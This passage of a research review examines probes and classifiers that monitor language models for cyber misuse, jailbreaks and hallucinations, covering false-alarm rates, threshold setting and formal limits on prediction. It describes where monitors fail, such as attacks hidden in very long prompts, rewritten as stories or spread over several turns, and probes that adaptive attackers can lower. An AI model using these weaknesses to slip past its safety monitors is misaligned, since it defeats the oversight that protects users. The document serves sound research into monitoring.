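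The figures used here come from the full January version of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and the abstract by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues in the conference proceedings agrees with it. The conference website lists an older abstract, which gives a 5.4-fold saving, a refusal rate of 0.036 per cent and 560,000 red-teaming queries. Those figures match the two-stage system without a probe.

### Gemini and very long prompts

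*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Such prompts are hard to distinguish from requests for help with legitimate security work, and both resemble ordinary programming requests. The probes classify prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not its answers.

The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99 per cent of the attacks hidden in long prompts. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88 per cent. Its score for one attention head is

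score = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ) (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

where yⱼ is a transformed hidden state and q and v are learned lists of weights. Suppose one revealing token has a weight of 148 and every other token has a weight of 1. In a 1,000-token prompt, the revealing token contributes 13 per cent of the total weight. In a million-token prompt, it contributes about 0.015 per cent.

A design called MultiMax avoids this by keeping only the highest token score for each head. However, any one of a million tokens can have a misleadingly high score, and one version flagged 82 per cent of the harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

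The table compares several probes with Gemini models that received an instruction to classify the prompt. "Multi-turn" attacks become harmful only over several messages.

| Detector | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, known jailbreaks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 2.04% |
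| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe (ten-token windows) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 6.18% |

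No method was best under every distribution shift. The selected probe missed fewer long attacks and known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but about twice as many multi-turn attacks. When trained on long prompts, the attention probe had a slightly lower error than the selected probe but took 22 times as much compute to train. Kramár and colleagues conclude that better probe design must be combined with varied training data, which is consistent with the poor transfer of probes trained on a single pair of datasets.

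The weighted error makes all these detectors look more accurate than they are at catching attacks. The published values follow from

error = (50a + 2b + 5c) / 57

where a is the average false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, b is the same rate on harmless discussions of security, and c is the average share of attacks missed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a is 0.5 per cent, b is 16.9 per cent and c is 11.5 per cent, which gives 2.04 per cent. Weighting false alarms this heavily makes sense for traffic that is nearly all harmless, but a detector with an error of 2 per cent can still miss more than one attack in ten.

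A variant of the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.50 per cent, which is worse than both Flash and Pro, although the paper says at one point that it outperforms all the language models. A stronger argument for the probes is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash, the error was lower than for either alone, although the uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap. Google has since deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. The paper gives no escalation or refusal rates for that traffic, so its results can't be compared with Anthropic's.

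### The same threshold on other traffic

A false positive rate applies only to the kind of traffic on which it was measured. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested a probe that read the hidden states of Vicuna-7B. The researchers used 805 general instructions to set its threshold for a 1 per cent false positive rate, but the probe blocked 26 per cent of the harmless prompts in one benchmark. It also blocked 15 per cent of another collection of harmless prompts, chosen because models tend to refuse them. The benchmark pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject, so its harmless prompts are much closer than everyday questions to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

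Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, found a similar spread in a much larger model, Reflection AI's Beam-501B. Their detector is a small recurrent network that reads one layer at every token and remembers earlier parts of the conversation. They set its threshold so that it would flag at most 5 per cent of harmless conversations in their validation data. With the threshold fixed, it flagged these shares of harmless conversations from different sources:

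| Source | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% |
| Synthetic conversations from automated attacks | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | 19.3% |

The last figure has a standard error of 8.6 points, but the difference between coding sessions and deployment data is much too large to be due to chance. An operator who had tested only on coding sessions would have expected about one-twelfth as many false alarms as the deployment data produced.

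The detector found 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 per cent for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model given the same policy. The detector also flagged more harmless passages (10.8 per cent, compared with 7.2 per cent), but it still performed better when the researchers compared the two over the same range of false positive rates.

Alfano and colleagues trained matching detector networks on labels for either single passages or whole conversations. The networks trained on passage labels were much better at locating harmful requests, while those trained on conversation labels were slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm. The choice of labels depends on whether the operator wants to stop one answer or review an account.

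Long conversations add another difficulty, because each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the standard formula for n independent checks with a false positive rate of p:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5 per cent, the chance is 40 per cent after ten checks and 64 per cent after 20. Checks within one conversation are not fully independent, so the true figure will usually be lower, but it can't be calculated from the rate for a single check alone.

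Gao tested monitors that predicted whether an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B would follow hidden instructions it had just read in a tool's output. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but with its threshold set for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once in ten attempts. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, had actual rates of 18.7 and 20.0 per cent. Gao had decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 cases in which the agent followed the instructions, and so considers it too small to settle how well the monitors work.

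Setting a strict threshold also takes many harmless examples. To be 95 per cent confident that the false positive rate is no higher than α, the number of independent harmless cases must be at least

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

For α = 5 per cent, this number is 59. For the 0.05 per cent at which Constitutional Classifiers++ operated, it is about 6,000. The examples must come from the same kind of traffic as the system will handle.

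Attackers who know about a probe can adapt to it and lower its scores. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

Operators may accept many false alarms if each one causes users little trouble. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models and sends most blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. After outside researchers found a way past them, a retrained classifier blocked that technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more routine coding work. The company at first blocked almost all biology requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that new rules and training data later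 cut the number of redirected requests by about 85 per cent. Anthropic describes these classifiers as smaller AI systems and does not mention probes, so they illustrate the drawbacks of a cautious threshold rather than the accuracy of internal signals.

### Harmful exchanges, compliance and hallucinations

Most of these systems detect harm already in the text rather than forecast whether the model will comply. The Gemini probes detect harmful prompts, so they could share the weakness of filters that mostly stop attacks that would have failed anyway. One Gemini test set, made up of attacks rewritten as stories, gives some reason for concern. A judge model checked that the replies to these attacks were harmful, and the selected probe missed 42 per cent of the prompts, compared with 9 per cent of plain short attacks. The rewriting also hid the request, which may alone explain the difference.

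Anthropic's system and the detector for Beam are less exposed to this problem because they keep monitoring while the model answers. A refusal contains no harmful answer to detect, while a harmful answer provides more evidence as the model writes it. Anthropic's red-teaming also counted only attacks that produced detailed answers, so its vulnerability counts measure actual success.

There appears to be no published account of a hallucination probe running on a live service. False details are far more common than requests for weapons, so rarity is not the obstacle. The best entity probes for long answers detected about 70 per cent of invented details at a false positive rate of 10 per cent. If one detail in ten is invented, 1,000 details would produce 70 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so 44 per cent of warnings would be correct. That could be good enough to flag a detail, such as a date,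 for checking, but not to delete it.

Practical difficulties may be part of the reason. Khatri (2026) points out in *Undercurrent* that the usual tools for reading activations were built for research and do not run inside the software that serves live traffic. Khatri's open-source library runs inside that software and lets a probe either stop an answer before the next token or score it in the background without delaying it. A probe also must be refitted when the model changes. Rathmayr and colleagues note that each of their probes works with only one model, one layer and one numerical precision, although collecting new hidden states takes less than an hour per model on a single GPU.

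Commercial products can avoid these problems by analyzing only the text. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, built its hallucination detector around a language model that acts as a judge. The detector is for applications that answer from retrieved documents. A judge costs more to run than a probe, but it works on closed models, whose hidden states the customer cannot see.

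## Formal limits on prediction

More data and better training can improve a predictor, but some limits would remain. Two of these limits have been proved mathematically. Random sampling caps the AUROC of any forecast made from the prompt, and a detector trained only on true statements can't in general learn to recognise false ones. The arguments about later computation and shortcuts are mostly simplified models of the experimental results and may not describe every language model.

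### Random sampling

Suppose that half of all prompts lead to a failure with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.3, and that a predictor knows these probabilities exactly. If the model answers 1,000 prompts of each kind once, the expected results are:

| | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with probability 0.7 | 700 | 300 |
| Prompts with probability 0.3 | 300 | 700 |

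The 1,000 failures and 1,000 successes make 1,000,000 pairs. The predictor puts 700 × 700 = 490,000 of them in the right order and 300 × 300 = 90,000 in the wrong order. In the other 420,000 pairs both prompts have the same probability, so each pair counts as half:

AUROC = (490,000 + 210,000) / 1,000,000 = 0.70

*Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* proves that ranking cases by the true probability of the outcome given the prompt is optimal, so no predictor that uses only the prompt can do better. The prompt's hidden states don't raise this limit, because they are the same whether the answer turns out right or wrong.

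Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, give a formula for the general case:

highest AUROC = 1 − E[min(p(1 − p′), p′(1 − p))] / (2θ(1 − θ))

Here p and p′ are the failure probabilities of two randomly chosen prompts, E is the average over such pairs, and θ is the overall failure rate. In the example, the minimum is 0.21 for two prompts of the same kind and 0.09 for two of different kinds. The average is 0.15, which gives 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.70 again. If the failure probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest possible AUROC would be 0.83.

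The ceiling therefore depends on the prompts. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.3 and 0.7, the same perfect predictor would score 0.90, so a lower AUROC on a new dataset doesn't always mean a predictor has become worse. The ceiling also depends on the label. If a prompt counts as a failure when at least three of five answers fail, the prompts in the example would fail 16 or 84 per cent of the time, and the ceiling would rise from 0.70 to 0.84. But that label describes the majority of five answers, and a user usually gets only one.

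Researchers need each prompt's failure probability to measure how close a probe is to the ceiling. Estimating these probabilities from a few sampled answers makes the ceiling look too high, because chance spreads the observed frequencies further apart than the true probabilities. In the example, the formula would give a ceiling of about 0.82 with five answers per prompt. With one answer per prompt, every frequency would be 0 or 1 and the apparent ceiling would be 1. Ushio and colleagues propose a correction for some kinds of distorted probability estimates, but the correction requires a separate set of observed outcomes.

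Greedy decoding, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used, removes the limit by always picking the most probable next token. Every failure probability is then 0 or 1, so the highest possible AUROC is 1. Reading the internal states during generation also raises the highest possible AUROC, because the tokens already written show how the earlier random choices turned out.

### Computation still to come

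Under greedy decoding, the prompt and the model's weights fix the answer, so a predictor with enough computing power could run the model itself. In principle, the hidden state at the last prompt token would be enough to predict the answer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in standard language models with randomly chosen starting weights and ordinary training, the probability that two different prompts give exactly the same last-token state is zero. The proof requires smooth components and does not cover compressed weights, but billions of comparisons in six models turned up no identical states.

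This hidden state may therefore contain the information needed to predict a greedy answer, but in a form that a small probe can't use. To use all of that information, a predictor would have to work out the prompt from the hidden state and then carry out the model's remaining computation. Nikolaou and colleagues can reconstruct a prompt efficiently from the hidden states of all its tokens, but they leave open how to do so from the last token's hidden state alone.

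Suppose a model multiplies two 20-digit numbers over several hundred tokens of working. A linear probe at the end of the prompt would have to predict every error in that working from one weighted sum of activations. This seems unlikely to succeed, and it may partly explain why Lugoloobi and colleagues found that failures on school competition problems became harder to predict when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. But no theorem shows that a probe of the usual size must fail on such a task in a real model.

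Predicting a failure can also take much less work than finding the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a model that has to decrypt a message without the key. If the encryption is secure, no efficient method can guess the message better than chance, so when there are many possible messages, it is easy to predict that the model will get it wrong. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) reports something similar for ordinary questions. Before GPT-OSS-20B began reasoning, linear classifiers on the hidden states of the last prompt token separated questions the model could solve from those it could not with 98 to 99 per cent accuracy. These classifiers predict whether a question is beyond the model's ability, which is a coarser prediction than whether a particular attempt will fail.

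When the model samples its tokens, later text adds new information as well as computation. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied this in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They restarted the model from various points in reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer, and measured how often the new continuations were correct. Some wrong attempts remained recoverable to the end, but others reached a point after which at most about one continuation in ten succeeded.

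Subhnil and colleagues define this point using the highest chance of success at the current step or any later one, because an attempt can go astray and then recover. They prove that the text so far does not determine this value if any uncertainty about it remains. Reading the model's hidden states does not remove this limit, because the model computes them from the same text. A probe can still estimate the value's average over possible continuations. The researchers did not measure how much uncertainty remained in their data, and they do not use the theorem to explain their results.

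Later computation can't explain some of the failures in those results. One kind of probe, trained to find the point of no return in the 4-billion-parameter model, read the whole finished attempt, yet it never did better in ten runs than a rule that used only the attempt's length. The researchers suspect that their labels, based on 4 to 16 continuations at each point, were too noisy.

How a probe is trained can also determine which failures it detects. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one probe was trained on whether the final answer was correct. In 76 per cent of pairs, it gave the attempt with a point of no return a higher predicted correctness than the recoverable attempt. Another probe on the same hidden states, trained partly on how often continuations succeeded, did so in only 40 per cent. When applied to finished attempts with a threshold of 0.5, the final-answer probe missed 81 per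 cent of the wrong attempts with a point of no return and 47 per cent of the recoverable ones.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a related limit on jailbreak filters. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it constructs models for which no efficient outside filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof covers only filters that have no access to the model's internals.

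### A shortcut that reverses

A probe can fail on new data even when the hidden states still contain a useful signal. Two features are enough to show how. Suppose a probe computes the score

s = x₁ + 2x₂

The feature x₁ averages 1 higher in failures than in successes in every dataset. The feature x₂ averages 1 higher in failures in the training data, but 1 lower in the new data. It might represent the type of task, if most errors come from summaries in the training data and from questions in the new data. Within each group, the two features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1.

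The variance of the score within each group is then 1 + 2² = 5. If Δ is the difference between the average scores of failures and successes, and σ² is the variance within each group, the gap between a random failure and a random success has a mean of Δ and a variance of 2σ². The failure scores higher whenever this gap is positive, so

AUROC = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. In the training data, Δ is 1 + 2 = 3, which gives Φ(0.95) = 0.83. In the new data, Δ is 1 − 2 = −1, which gives Φ(−0.32) = 0.38. The same formula gives the AUROC of other ways to combine the features:

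| Score | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| x₁ alone | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.50 | 0.84 |

Ordinary training would tend to produce x₁ + x₂, because it has the highest AUROC on the training data. A shortcut such as the type of task could easily have half the random variance of x₁, in which case the best weight for x₂ would be 2. Testing on more prompts from the same dataset would not reveal the problem, because the shortcut improves prediction there too.

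A linear probe trained on equal amounts of both kinds of data would give x₂ no weight, because on average x₂ no longer separates failures from successes. The probe would score 0.76 on both kinds, 0.08 below the best score on the original data. Better transfer can therefore require some loss on familiar data.

This example is invented, and real hidden states have thousands of related features. It shows that shortcuts can produce the pattern seen in the experiments, including AUROCs below 0.5, but not that shortcuts caused the pattern there. The evidence that real detectors use shortcuts comes from direct tests, such as the task-type rule of Dubanowska and colleagues.

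### What retraining, recalibration and new thresholds can repair

"Distribution shift" covers several changes that need different remedies:

| What changes | Effect on AUROC | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| How common failures are | none | adjust the probabilities |
| The scale of all scores, with their order unchanged | none | recalibrate or set a new threshold |
| Typical scores in each subject or language | often falls on mixed data | correct each group separately |
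| The mix of predictable and unpredictable cases | changes even for a perfect predictor | none, unless more information becomes available |
| How a feature relates to failure | can fall below 0.5 | retrain on labelled new examples or more varied data |
| Whether the model registers the relevant feature at all | falls towards 0.5 | use a different signal |

If only the frequency of failures changes, the correction is simple. It works with odds, meaning a probability p divided by 1 − p:

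new odds = old odds × (overall odds in the new data / overall odds in the training data)

Suppose half of the training cases were failures, but only 1 per cent of the new cases are. A predicted failure probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The overall odds of failure fall from 1 to 1/99, so the predicted odds must be multiplied by 1/99. This gives odds of about 0.09 and a corrected probability of about 0.08. The correction assumes that the internal states within each group, failures and successes, are distributed as they were in training.

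A correction curve is enough for recalibration when only the scale of the scores is distorted. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that a correction curve that always rises leaves AUROC unchanged. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) shows that isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls, recovers the true probabilities if the ranking is already the best possible.

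Neither result helps when the score ranks cases in the wrong order. In the two-feature example, isotonic regression on the new data would give every case the same probability. Reversing the score would raise AUROC from 0.38 to 0.62, but x₁ alone would still do better, and retraining on the new data could reach 0.84. Retraining works here because the hidden states still contain both features. It may not help with encoded requests that the model can't decode.

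Unlabelled data may not reveal which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose a probe used only x₂, and failures and successes were equally common. Its AUROC would fall from 0.76 to 0.24 between the two datasets, but an operator who monitored only its scores would not notice, because their overall distribution would be the same in both.

### Learning without examples of errors

A detector that learns only from true statements faces a different difficulty, because a statement it hasn't seen may be false or may simply not have come up yet. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, turned this into a formal game. In their terms, a "language" is a set of true statements, and each possible language describes one way the world could be. The game has these steps:

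- An adversary picks the true language K from a known list of candidates, which may be infinite. It also picks a set G, which contains everything the model can output.
- At each step, the adversary shows the detector one statement from K. Every true statement must appear eventually, in any order, and repeats are allowed.
- The detector may ask whether particular statements are in G. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates, meaning that G contains anything outside K.

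The detector succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its guesses are right. It gets no feedback and may never determine that it has reached this point.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed on a list of languages if and only if a learner can identify the true language from the same examples. E. Mark Gold introduced the study of such identification in 1967, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when it is possible. Few lists of languages meet Angluin's condition. *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026) provides computer-checked versions of central parts of both results.

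A small example shows why detection can be impossible. Suppose the statements are positive whole numbers, and the candidates for K are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. The model can output every number, and the detector knows this. The adversary repeats 1 until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates, which it must eventually do because K might be {1}. The adversary then repeats 2 until the detector makes the same guess again, and moves on to 3.

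The adversary can make any detector fail. If the detector ever stops guessing that the model hallucinates, the adversary stays at the current number n. Then K is {1, …, n}, the model does hallucinate, and the detector is wrong from then on. Otherwise every number eventually appears, so K contains all of them and the model never hallucinates, but the detector keeps guessing that it does.

The paper's example is wrong. It describes detection as impossible when the i-th language contains all multiples of i, but a learner can eventually identify such a language by always guessing that i is the smallest number seen so far. The smallest number in the language is i itself, which must appear at some finite step, and the guess is correct from then on. The theorem does not depend on this example.

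The proof of the equivalence runs in both directions. If a learner can identify K, a detector can check more and more of the model's outputs against the learner's current guess. Conversely, if a working detector exists, the learner can keep every candidate language that contains all the examples so far and run the detector on each one as if it were the model's output. A candidate that lacks some string in K eventually misses an example, and the detector eventually flags any candidate that contains strings outside K. In the long run, the first candidate on the list to pass both checks is K.

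If the adversary must show every possible statement, labelled true or false, detection becomes possible for every countable list of languages, meaning any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The detector only has to check whether the model can output any of the statements labelled false. If the model hallucinates, one of its false outputs will eventually appear with that label.

### How far the theorem applies

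The game assumes that every statement is clearly true or false, that the examples contain no mistakes, and that the model receives no prompts. It also gives the detector unlimited computing power and requires it to be right only eventually. Karbasi and colleagues point out that many of these assumptions help the detector, which strengthens the negative result. The same assumptions weaken the positive result, because no real dataset contains every false statement. The paper leaves open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it can tolerate wrong labels.

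The detector in the game also has a different task from the probes in most experiments. It gives a single verdict on everything the model could ever output, and one false statement is enough for that verdict to be "hallucinates". A probe rates individual answers and can be useful even if it makes mistakes, so the theorem sets no upper limit on its AUROC.

The theorem also does not cover detectors that read hidden states, because it represents the model only as a set of outputs. Whether the negative result extends to them depends on whether the model's internals contain information about what is true. In the example with whole numbers, the detector already has full information about what the model can output but lacks information about K. If the adversary can choose K independently of the model's weights, reading those weights adds nothing. A real model, however, has learned from a large amount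 of mostly true text, so its hidden states may contain evidence about the truth that the detector's own examples lack.

Most hallucination probes learn from labelled errors, so it matters whether learning can still succeed when those errors are incomplete. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) studies a learner that sees examples from a true language and a harmful one, and must identify the part of the true language that is not harmful. The harmful examples need not cover everything outside that safe part. For some collections of languages, no learner can succeed at this task.

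Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that an incomplete set of negative examples gives the learner no extra power, which seems too general. In the example with whole numbers, if K is {1, …, n}, a single label marking n + 1 as false is enough to show that the model hallucinates, whereas labels marking negative numbers as false would be useless, however many there were. The value of the labels depends on whether the labelled errors resemble those the detector has to catch. For a hallucination probe, they would need to include the errors based on real associations that Cheang and colleagues found hard to detect.

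Richer true examples can sometimes replace labelled errors. In *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) attach a "colour" to every prefix of each example, roughly as comments annotate a computer program. They prove that suitable colours make every countable list of languages identifiable, and that an alphabet of k symbols needs at most k + 1 colours. Combined with the first part of Karbasi's proof, this would allow detection without labelled errors. But the colours must be chosen to help distinguish the languages, and the theorem does not show that ordinary comments or written reasoning do this.

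A learner can also generate its own negative examples. In *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026), the learner starts with a guess that includes the whole true language and much more. Random samples from this guess are almost certainly false, so the learner can treat them as errors, narrow the guess and repeat. This works only while the guess is much larger than the true language. Most of what a good language model writes may be true, so a detector could not safely label the model's samples as false without checking them.
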